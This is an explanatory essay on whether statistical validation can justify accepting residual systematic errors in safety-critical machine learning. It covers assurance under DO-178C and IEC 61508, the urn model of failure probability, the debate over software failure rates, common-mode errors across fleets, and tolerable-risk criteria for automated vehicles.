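# Statistical validation as grounds for accepting residual systematic errors in safety-critical machine learning

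## Random and systematic failures, and how each has been controlled

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and car emergency brakes. Before such a system goes into service, its makers have to show that the danger it poses is low enough to accept. When part of the system is a function learned from data, developers now often do this by statistical validation. They run the function on a sample of test cases and use the results to infer an upper bound on how often it will fail in use.

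Safety engineers have long used failure rates, but mainly for parts that break. They have handled design mistakes by finding and removing them one at a time. A learned function also contains mistakes, but nobody can remove them in that way. A developer who relies on statistical validation is therefore asking a regulator and the public to accept errors that remain in the product and will recur whenever the same conditions recur.

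### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (*hazard*, 2013) and risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (*risk*, 2013). For example, a closing stamping press in a factory is a hazard, and the risk depends on how often a hand is likely to be in the way and how bad the injury would be. To reduce the risk, the builder fits a guard with a switch, and a relay that cuts the motor when the guard opens. Some risk remains because the relay may stick. Engineers call the risk that remains after all protective measures the residual risk.

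Risk never reaches zero. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, treats a system as safe once its risk falls below the tolerable risk, the level society accepts in a given context. An airliner and a military aircraft of the same build can have different tolerable risks. The fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was only 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day could expect about 25,000 years to pass before a fatal accident.

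### A worn relay and a wrong line of code

The relay in the press sticks because its contacts pit and eventually weld together. Nobody can tell which relay in a batch will fail next, or when. But a manufacturer who tests a thousand of them until they fail learns the failure rate, and can expect much the same rate from the next thousand made and used in the same way. This is a random failure. Such failures come from physical wear or chance events in hardware, and engineers can predict only their rate. The builder can replace relays before they get old, or wire two in series so that the motor keeps running only if both stick.

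Now suppose the builder replaces the relay with a small computer, and a programmer writes a line that reads the guard switch only at the start of each stroke. An operator who opens the guard mid-stroke gets no protection. This is true of every press that runs the program, from its first day, even though no part has worn out. The wrong line is a systematic error, and the failure it causes is a systematic failure. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) gives the official definition, a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the like. According to a note in *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, such failures occur with a probability of 1 once certain conditions hold.

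A systematic error can go undetected for years. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Duplication helps much less than it does with relays, because a second computer running the same program fails at the same moment as the first. Even separately written programs share mistakes. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which independent versions of one program failed together on substantially more tests than expected.

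The boundary between random and systematic failures is not exact. The IEC ties random hardware failure to degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called that definition incomplete, giving the example of a few stray photons that flip a bit in memory. In risk calculations, such chance events should be grouped with wear, because only their rate is predictable.

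The distinction determines which failures go into the calculation. Another message in the same thread, *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the IEC's reasoning that engineers can quantify the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the functional safety consultancy exida, gives a second reason. Members of the standards committee left systematic failures out of the rate because they thought a change could fix each one permanently. That is a fair assumption for the press, which never fails in the same way again once somebody finds and rewrites the faulty line.

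### Design-based assurance, step by step

Design-based assurance developed around this assumption. It draws confidence from how people specified, built, reviewed and verified a system, without a measured failure rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls its version development assurance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular on how to show that aircraft systems are safe, uses the term for all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. For a simple device, exhaustive tests and direct inspection can be enough. Complex or highly integrated systems rely on disciplined development instead, because the FAA accepts that testing them exhaustively may be impossible, when nobody can determine all the states the system can be in, or impractical, when there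 are too many tests to run.

The work begins with a hazard analysis. In aviation, analysts work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped, worked incorrectly, or operated when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the last two are often worse than a loss of function.

The severity of the outcome then determines how much rigour is required. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The National Academies committee gives traffic lights at an intersection as a candidate for SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight control as a candidate for SIL 4. A higher level usually involves more redundancy, more demanding testing and tighter limits on design and operation. Each level also corresponds to a range of failure rates. For a function in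 continuous use, the range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

Aviation uses development assurance levels, lettered A to E. The table below lists the FAA's severity classes and allowable probabilities alongside the software levels of DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the industry's guidance on aircraft software. It also gives Rushby's count of the objectives a developer must meet at each level.

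| Worst effect of a failure | Allowable average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 65 |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 57 |
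| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | about 10⁻³ or less | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E | none |

Engineers next write down what the system must do, divide that into requirements for each component, and keep a record that links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can use this record to find required functions that are missing and code that no requirement calls for. For the press, a requirement might be that the motor must stop whenever the guard opens, at any point in the stroke. A reviewer who compares the faulty line of code with that requirement can see that they conflict. Reviews also cover plans, designs and the tracing record, and people outside the development team must carry out some of the checks. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, explains that engineers use analysis where a test would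 be inconclusive or too expensive.

Structural testing then measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level A the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code cuts the motor when the guard is open or the emergency button is pressed, testers need one case with neither condition, one with only the guard open and one with only the button pressed. They derive the cases from the requirements and measure the coverage on the code. Rushby notes that, besides making testing thorough, this means engineers have to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from vague ones would never reach every branch. It also exposes as dead code any branch that no requirement-based test can reach.

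When a test fails, an engineer follows the record back to the faulty line of code or requirement, corrects it, and repeats the tests that the change could affect.

It is hard to say precisely how well these controls work. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error, and he credited this partly to factors outside the guidance, such as scrupulous accident investigation, experienced companies and slow change in aircraft designs. That record ended with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

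### Why aircraft software carries no failure probability

The table lists a probability of 10⁻⁹ beside Level A, but the guidance does not support the inference that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. DO-178C (2012) explicitly warns that development to a software level does not imply a failure rate. It adds that the available methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote with approval. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the omission of a failure rate for software as intentional. The guidance sets numerical safety objectives for hardware and requires a rigorous development process for software.

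The FAA had given the reason decades earlier, in a previous edition of its circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988). Once design, development and testing are over, the agency wrote, nobody can feasibly work out how many software errors are left, or of what kinds. A developer who knew of a dangerous error would correct it, so the errors that matter are the ones nobody has found, and a list of completed reviews contains no count of those. (IEC 61508 is more permissive and recommends probabilistic testing of software.)

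Regulators tolerate a certain rate for each kind of failure, but the objectives for software all concern correctness, and developers meet more of them at the higher levels. Rushby found this puzzling, and thought that little attention had been paid to why more evidence of correctness should produce a lower rate of failure. The puzzle was tolerable in aviation as long as people could remove the errors they found.

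### What training produces

This method does not suit some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian in a photograph, because nobody can write the requirement in a form that a programmer could turn into code. Machine learning uses examples instead of a written rule. In supervised learning, developers collect inputs such as photographs and attach the correct answer, called a label, to each. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, of which a large neural network has millions or billions, to reduce a measure of error on these training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples, the test data, to find out how well the model does on inputs not used in training.

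In the simplest arrangement, training then stops and the parameters stay fixed while the model is in service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French aerospace, rail and car engineers, covers only this arrangement, as a reasonable first step towards certification. In Pai's account, the trained model is then a deterministic function *f*, which assigns an answer to every possible input and always gives the same answer to the same input. Let *g* be the true function, usually unknown, which assigns the required answer to each input. The model generalises perfectly if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every input *x* in its domain, including those absent from the training data. Real models fall short of this. Wherever *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*), the model makes an error, and it repeats that error every time *x* occurs.

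By the IEC's definition, then, a learned function fails systematically. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", but the chance enters during development, before the system ships. The training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, so a different sample would have produced a different model. The form of model that the developers chose may also be unable to match *g* exactly, and the algorithm may not find the best available parameters.

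The inputs that matter depend on where people use the system. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as freeways in daylight and good weather. Nobody should trust the model's answers on inputs that its training data doesn't cover. Even within the ODD, possible camera images vary so much that developers can collect only a tiny fraction of them.

### A missed sign on a taxiway

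Pai's worked example shows where the older method stops working. An aircraft has a forward-facing camera and a neural network to detect the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. If the crew are distracted and taxi towards such an area, the system alerts them. The aircraft may be moving at 30 knots, and the network must detect signs up to 85 metres away. It classifies each image as sign or no sign. Ordinary code then confirms a sign if enough of 12 successive results are positive.

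Design-based assurance suits the counting code well because an engineer can write the code's requirement in a sentence, trace that sentence to a few lines, test every branch and correct any faults. The network is harder to assure this way. In one test, on a wet taxiway at dusk, it might miss the sign in all 12 images.

An engineer looking for the violated requirement finds only the top-level one, that the system must detect No Entry signs. The National Academies committee observes that it is not clear how one would even specify that an image contains a car, and that for a learned component the training examples replace the written specification. A specification made of examples is always incomplete, so its users have to assume that the model will respond sensibly to inputs that lie between them. A reviewer can check that the labels are right and that the collection includes wet taxiways and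 dusk, but has no written requirement to compare with the model's behaviour on this particular image.

The engineer also cannot trace the requirement down to particular parameters. No parameter in the network stands for the white bar on the sign or the glare on wet concrete, because every answer depends on a great many parameters together. Measuring code coverage does not help either, since the program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a handful of images may exercise all of it. The committee concluded that engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large model to detect gaps and errors. They can sometimes discover that a model has learned the wrong thing. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears, but engineers could not fix this by deleting a rule, because nobody had written one about snow.

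To repair the fault, engineers can collect more pictures of wet signs at dusk and retrain the network, and the committee prescribes a standing cycle of this kind for situations new to a system. But retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so the new version may recognise this sign and get wrong another that the old one recognised. Learning algorithms also tend to lose accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and a wet sign at dusk may well be a rare case. Rerunning the old tests will catch some of the new errors, but it will not show that the fault is gone and everything else is unchanged. Engineers can often show both after correcting a line of code, and the standards committee had that kind of correction in mind when it left systematic failures out of the rate.

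Engineers can still find and fix some causes of systematic failure. If annotators misplaced the boxes on a batch of images, they can redraw them. Engineers can change the backgrounds of test images to see whether the model's answers change, and can break up accidental correlations in the training data before the model learns them. These measures reduce the number of errors but do not identify the ones that remain.

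### Accuracy targets

The committee keeps the main steps of traditional safety engineering but changes their content. Designers divide the operating conditions into scenarios and specify, for each one, how much training data the component needs and in what ways the data must vary. They plot accuracy against the amount of data and use the curve to choose an accuracy target. A separate team collects its own data for verification. The committee describes the choice of target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the component's error rate and the work needed to handle its errors elsewhere in the design.

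An accuracy target such as 99 percent would be strange under DO-178C. Developers who set one accept, before training starts, that the model will be wrong in one case out of a hundred, without knowing which cases.

An error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, counts as excellent, while the most critical subsystems need failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The National Academies committee considers this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because the ImageNet figure counts wrong answers per picture, whereas targets such as 10⁻⁹ normally refer to hours of operation. A system that uses 12 pictures can also tolerate a few errors, provided they do not all occur together, as they did on the wet taxiway. Still, no plausible conversion between the units would close a gap of seven orders of magnitude by itself, and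 the committee expects designers to design the rest of the system to allow for a component that is sometimes wrong.

Formal methods can currently certify a network only against certain narrow classes of disturbance, such as small changes to the pixels, and they do not scale to large networks. The committee concludes that verification has to rely on testing to check coverage of the operating conditions, estimate the error rate, and look for signs that the model has learned an irrelevant cue like the snow.

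## Treating a repeatable error as a probability

Testing can estimate a network's error rate only if the network has one, and it is not obvious that it does. If a network with fixed parameters misses the wet No Entry sign at dusk, its probability of failure is 1 on that image and 0 on any image it gets right. Neither probability resembles the failure rate of a relay, which describes failures that occur at random.

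Which image arrives next is a matter of chance. Ladkin (2017), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, explains this with an urn of balls, a model that goes back to Bernoulli's work of 1713. Each ball carries the number of one possible input, and inputs that occur more often in use have more balls. A ball is white if the program handles its input correctly and black if it doesn't, so every number has a fixed colour. But someone who draws without looking, and puts the ball back each time, draws black with a probability equal to the share of black balls in the urn.

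### Adding up the wrong inputs

Pai gives the same idea as a formula. With *f* for the trained model and *g* for the true function, as before:

P(failure) = Σ 1[*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)] · Pr(*x*)

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. The bracketed term is 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets *x* right, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that *x* is the input that occurs in use. Engineers call the set of these probabilities for all inputs the operational profile. The sum is the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.

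*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) calls the result the probability of misclassification per random input, meaning the share of wrong answers in an infinite sequence of independently chosen inputs. The paper treats it as an extension of an older measure, the probability of failure on demand, which IEC 61508 uses for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown.

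Suppose a sign detector receives only six kinds of image and gives the same output for every image of a given kind. Two airports use it, one inland and dry, the other on a rainy coast.

| Kind of image containing a sign | Detector's answer | Frequency inland | Frequency on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, ordinary daylight | right | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| Dry, low sun behind the sign | wrong | 0.004 | 0.001 |
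| Dry, dusk or night | right | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| Wet, daylight | right | 0.080 | 0.220 |
| Wet, dusk | wrong | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Wet, night | right | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| **Probability of failure** | | **0.005** | **0.020** |

With the same network, the detector fails on one image in 200 at the inland airport and one in 50 at the coastal airport. Low sun causes four fifths of the inland failures, while wet dusk causes 95 percent of the coastal ones, so retraining the network for the inland airport might do very little for the coastal one.

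Neither figure applies to a crew already on a wet taxiway at dusk, whose chance of a missed sign is 1. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) gives a similar example of a healthy man of 60 who is about to take two strides forward. His chance of dying depends on whether he is standing in his garden or on the parapet of a 50-storey building, and it can't be usefully estimated without knowing which.

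Real categories are rarely all right or all wrong. In that case the engineer multiplies the frequency of each category by the model's error rate within it, and adds the products. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent. A tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. If the supplier had promised 90 percent for use in Germany, one tester would pass the product and the other would reject it, and both would have done their sums correctly. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, which gives 90.7 percent. (The mix of conditions on a road is much harder to establish.)

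The formula holds only under certain conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) listed them in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* because developers kept trying to derive a safety integrity level (SIL) by looking up their software's failure-free hours in a table in IEC 61508. The output must depend only on the current input, not on anything stored from earlier runs. Successive trials must be independent, with a constant probability of failure, and somebody must notice every failure. Future inputs must also follow exactly the same distribution as those in the operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. The operating record doesn't contain the input that switches this mode on, because nobody regarded maintenance as operation. A new customer's equipment occasionally sends that input, and the software fails each time,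 even though old and new use match in every other respect.

An image classifier with fixed parameters satisfies the memory condition more easily than most software, since it keeps nothing from one picture to the next. Independence is harder to satisfy, because twelve successive pictures of one wet sign are nearly identical, and a detector that misses the first will probably miss the rest. For functions that take a series of inputs, Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole series as a single input. For the aircraft, this means counting failures per approach to a sign.

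### Charging the errors to the hardware budget

Once a model's errors have a probability, an engineer can enter it in a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components into the probability of a dangerous event. In aviation practice, engineers leave errors in conventional software out of these trees. Pai included the network's missed detections alongside hardware failures and acknowledged that this departed from convention. He described the network's modelled failure behaviour as equivalent to random failure.

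Braband and Schäbe had already proposed this for IEC 61508 in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Jens Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. Each SIL allows a certain rate of dangerous random failures. In an ordinary system, the hardware can use the whole allowance because the standard assumes that disciplined development has made software errors negligible. Braband and Schäbe would give part of the allowance to the learned function.

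They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. The measurements of each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The rule is to answer "left" if the measurement is at or below a threshold *z*, and "right" if it is above. Suppose the dangerous mistake is to call a left object right. If left objects have mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the probability of that mistake is

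α = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*)/*σ*)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below *t*. The system has to learn *m* and *σ* from a sample of objects, so both may be wrong. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace each estimate with a pessimistic bound, and write γ for the probability that the true value lies beyond that bound. There are two estimates, so they charge the system α + 2γ.

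At SIL 1, a function that acts on demand may fail on at most one demand in ten. Half of this, 0.05, is allotted to the hardware and half to the learned rule. Within the rule's half, α is set to 0.025 and γ to 0.0125.

The sorting rule always gives the same answer to the same measurement, although Braband and Schäbe attribute the failures to "a random behavior of the software itself". α comes from the variety of objects that arrive, as in Pai's formula. γ comes from chance in the selection of the training sample, and Braband and Schäbe concede that reading it as a probability requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability can express a degree of belief. The budget therefore adds a frequency of mistakes to a degree of doubt about what the system has learned. Adding them is reasonable when deciding whether to accept a system, but the sum is a different kind of quantity from the wear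 rate of a relay.

The example also depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. At SIL 1, the threshold has to lie about 2 standard deviations above the mean of the left objects. At SIL 4, which allows one failure in 10,000 demands, the same split would move it to about 4. Hardly any training examples fall that far out, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

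Braband and Schäbe call the example academic for this reason, and they set other researchers a slightly harder problem. The researchers are given some points on a plane that belong to two groups, without knowing what produced them, and must find assumptions under which a safety argument could meet a recognised standard. If nobody can solve this, they write, at least some kinds of AI are unusable for safety-related work. In the meantime, they see two ways to avoid a long assessment. Developers can restrict AI to uses where its mistakes injure nobody, or have a simpler conventional system check every dangerous decision and block the wrong ones.

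Braband and Schäbe also had to deal with IEC 61508, where a table of software design techniques in Part 3 marks "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as NR, or not recommended, for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Milburn and Erskine (2019), writing about railways, take this as advice against AI in general above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe read it more narrowly, because the explanatory text in Part 7 describes AI that forecasts and corrects faults or supports maintenance, and the next entry in the table concerns systems that reconfigure themselves while running. They think the entry reflects a worry about control systems that react unpredictably to their own faults, and so does not apply to a learned function that does the system's ordinary job.

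The narrower reading fits the wording better, but it helps a developer little because it removes a prohibition without supplying a method. Braband and Schäbe go on to argue that statistically predictable behaviour can meet the standard's requirement for predictable behaviour. This is their own extension, since the standard calls for developers to reduce systematic errors until they are negligible, and a developer who budgets for a learned function's errors is not treating them as negligible.

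When engineers count residual errors toward a system's tolerable hazard rate, the errors often exceed it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains and concluded from the available performance data that learned components without a backup could not meet the hazard rate for SIL 3. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways still do not use AI for functions that require the higher SILs.

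### A third class of error in cars

The car industry classifies errors differently. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers unwanted vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI elements.

The sign detector could have all of these problems. If a memory chip in its computer wears out and corrupts a parameter, that is a random hardware error. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels in the code that prepares the images, that is a systematic error. If the chip and the code both work as designed and the network still misses the wet sign, the output is insufficient. Under the IEC's definition, the missed sign is as systematic as the swapped colours, but an engineer can correct the swapped colours in a minute and be confident that the error is gone.

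ISO handles malfunctions by adapting ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. For functional insufficiencies, it extends ISO 21448, which covers functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. The network's errors are therefore analyzed separately instead of being treated as hardware failures.

The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 also acknowledges that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements on the process or product" characteristics needed for an acceptably low residual risk, because AI has so many applications and changes so fast. The document offers principles instead, and each project has to construct its own argument that its system is safe. In aircraft software, by contrast, a developer at Level A has a fixed list of objectives to meet. ISO's reasons are practical, so they do not rule out a more detailed list in the future, and its catalogue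 already marks the document for revision.

### Whether software has a failure rate

Some safety engineers reject this approach entirely. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, says that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible and that attempting it does not help find the design problems that cause systematic failures. Tudor (2015), in an email to Littlewood titled *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, said more bluntly that software either works in its context of use or it doesn't.

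Daniels and Tudor later supported this with examples. One is a program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run. It works 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because the counter wraps around to zero. Anyone who had watched those successes would be most confident just before the failure.

Ladkin replied that such examples violate the assumptions of the model they are meant to refute. The counter carries a value over from earlier runs, so the runs are not independent, and a competent evaluator would reset the memory before each trial. For the program that fails on 29 February, the date is an input, and past dates are not a sample of future ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, called the leap-year case a textbook mistake in sampling. They could also point to the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British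 nuclear power station. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this target. The target was modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

Ladkin and Littlewood's main argument is that software has a reliability requirement whether or not anyone states it. If a shutdown function may fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and it cannot work unless its software does, then the software must not fail more often than that. IEC 61508 sets a limit for the function but does not require developers to show that the software meets its part. Ladkin and Littlewood found this odd, and knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately shown that the software did.

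Leaving the software out of the calculation can mislead designers. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a fault tree in which an accident happens if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. If an analyst gives the software a token rate such as 10⁻³¹, the third part seems to cause nearly all the risk. If the best rate anyone can justify for the software is 10⁻², the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate of the third part, and designers should work on that pair first.

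The two sides disagree less about feasibility than their tone suggests. Littlewood and Strigini agree that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service, because the testing would take far too long. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model might suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory. Sizewell B shows that Khlaaf's claim is too broad if it covers all software. Her claim is more convincing for general-purpose AI models, which her report also covers. She points out that these have no defined operating conditions, and without them there is no Pr(*x*) to put into the formula.

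Her complaint about design faults is harder to answer. A detector that failed only in wet daylight, on 2 percent of images, would have the same failure rate as the one at the coastal airport, and nobody could tell from that rate which conditions to avoid or which images to collect. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a function consistently performs badly. The argument from inherited requirements does not meet this objection. It proves that the software needs a low enough failure rate, but not that anyone can measure that rate or that a measured rate is sufficient evidence of safety.

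For conventional software, critics such as Daniels and Tudor recommend an alternative, which is better requirements and formal methods (mathematical proof that a program satisfies its specification). They cite almost 30 years of good service from aircraft software, though Littlewood and Strigini observe that this is itself a statistical argument, presented without the statistics. The alternative is mostly unavailable for a network that recognises signs, because there is no written specification to check it against. A developer who refuses to estimate the network's failure rate can therefore say little else about its remaining errors.

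### The same errors in every copy

Copies of a trained network all have the same parameters, so they all get the same inputs wrong, whereas relays from one batch wear out at different times. In terms of the urn, each car in a fleet draws from its own surroundings, but the same numbers are black for every car.

A repeatable error can make failures cluster without changing their average number. Suppose 1,000 cars carry a pedestrian detector that always fails on wet roads at dusk, and each car is driven once every evening. If each car had an independent 2 percent chance of meeting those conditions, about 20 would fail on a typical evening. If all the cars were instead in one city with the same weather, none would fail on 98 evenings out of 100, and all 1,000 would fail on the other two. The average would still be 20 per evening. Relays with the same failure rate would almost never all fail at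 once unless something such as a flood damaged them together.

As with duplicated programs, a second copy of the network in each car would not help. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore recommend that one of the two channels in their obstacle detector use conventional image processing with no AI. They also recommend that engineers test statistically whether the two channels fail independently.

One advantage of shared errors is that evidence from any copy applies to all of them. Daniels and Tudor disagree, arguing that running a million copies for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours, although both count equally in the statistics. Ladkin answers that the number of trials matters, not which copies perform them. He is right about the copies if the classifier has no memory, because they are then interchangeable. But Daniels and Tudor also ask why anyone should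 expect the surroundings in one hour to resemble those over a million hours, and his answer does not resolve that question. A million cars driven for one hour on a summer afternoon would supply plenty of data, but none from wet conditions at dusk.

Environments also differ between owners. Braband and Schäbe require all copies of a system to operate in at least similar environments. Otherwise, a single failure rate for the fleet is an average that may be inaccurate for almost every owner. With equal numbers of images from the two airports in the table, the average would be 0.0125, which is two and a half times the true rate at the inland airport and well below the rate at the coastal one.

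Rare errors are also likely to appear somewhere in a large fleet. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, calculated the chance that a system never fails during its working life. If it fails with probability θ on each independent use, the chance of surviving *T* uses is (1 − θ)^*T*. A nuclear protection system that acts twice a year for 30 years is used only 60 times, so even with θ = 10⁻³ it has a 94 percent chance of never failing. A critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, is used on 3 billion trips. With θ = 10⁻⁹ per trip, the expected number of failures across the fleet is three, and the chance of having none is 5 percent.

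## From tolerable harm to a permitted error rate

Once a developer can assign a probability to a network's errors, someone has to decide how high that probability may be. For the taxiway sign detector, Pai arrived at a limit of one missed image in ten, which looks lenient for safety equipment. The limit depends on a judgement about how much harm people will tolerate and on several assumptions about how a missed image leads to that harm.

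An acceptance criterion is the highest level of risk at which a developer may release a system. A validation target is the amount of testing, and the result, needed to show that the system meets the criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022), a paper on driverless cars, measures that testing in hours or representative miles. It notes that developers take their criteria largely from databases of fatal accidents and recordings of ordinary driving.

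### Rules for tolerable risk

Suppose human drivers kill ten people a year in some city, and switching entirely to driverless cars would cut that to nine. Whether this is good enough depends on the rule regulators follow.

A positive risk balance permits automated cars if they cause even slightly less harm than human drivers. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a German government ethics commission in support of this rule. The commission held that licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

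A developer required to make risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) must keep reducing it for as long as that is reasonable and feasible. If an affordable extra sensor would reduce deaths from nine to six, nine deaths are too many. ALARP therefore sets no numerical limit in advance. It is also hard to know when to stop improving a learned function, because developers can nearly always collect more images and retrain it.

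French engineers use a rule called *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good", to compare a new system with a recognised existing one. If an established driverless service would cause four deaths in the same traffic, a new one that causes nine deaths fails the test. Yu and colleagues think driverless cars have no such reference system yet, so developers usually compare them with skilled human drivers.

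A rule called minimum endogenous mortality derives an absolute limit from the natural death rates of particular age groups, without reference to other vehicles.

A comparison with human drivers depends on which drivers are chosen. Yu and colleagues cite calculations by Berk that put the human rate at about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from US accident data and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from German motorways. Rates this low can only refer to fatal accidents. A car that matched the US rate would have more than four times as many fatal accidents per hour as human drivers on German motorways.

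### The European Union's figure

A footnote in the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers could consider this figure when they bring a vehicle to market, but it is not a binding limit. They may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

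At a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, 1,500 driverless shuttles that each run for ten hours a day would kill about one person every two years.

The JRC, the European Commission's research service, says in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated data on road accidents in the EU. The regulation also requires manufacturers to take into account, where data exist, the performance of competent and careful drivers and the state of the art in technology. The JRC acknowledges that the figure doesn't account for the performance of careful drivers. Average accident data include crashes by drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a vehicle could meet the figure and still be more dangerous than a careful driver. The JRC adds that manufacturers may allow for the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, and that it may be good practice to tighten the criteria over time.

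The average also covers buses, coaches, trucks and cars on every kind of road. Human drivers rarely kill anyone in places like a quiet business park, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a slow shuttle there might permit more deaths than before. ETSC, a European road safety organisation, raised this objection when the regulation was still a draft. It warned that roads could become less safe if manufacturers applied old national data on mixed vehicle types to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It wanted recent data for the particular service and area, and a criterion stricter than current performance. Such data are hard to get because, according to the JRC, crash records are not simple to break down by the conditions in which a vehicle will operate, databases record severity in different ways, and the worst accidents are rare.

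*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) later added detailed requirements for valet parking, including a top speed of 30 km/h. The parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its path, with no permitted collision rate. The amendment did not change the 10⁻⁷ footnote.

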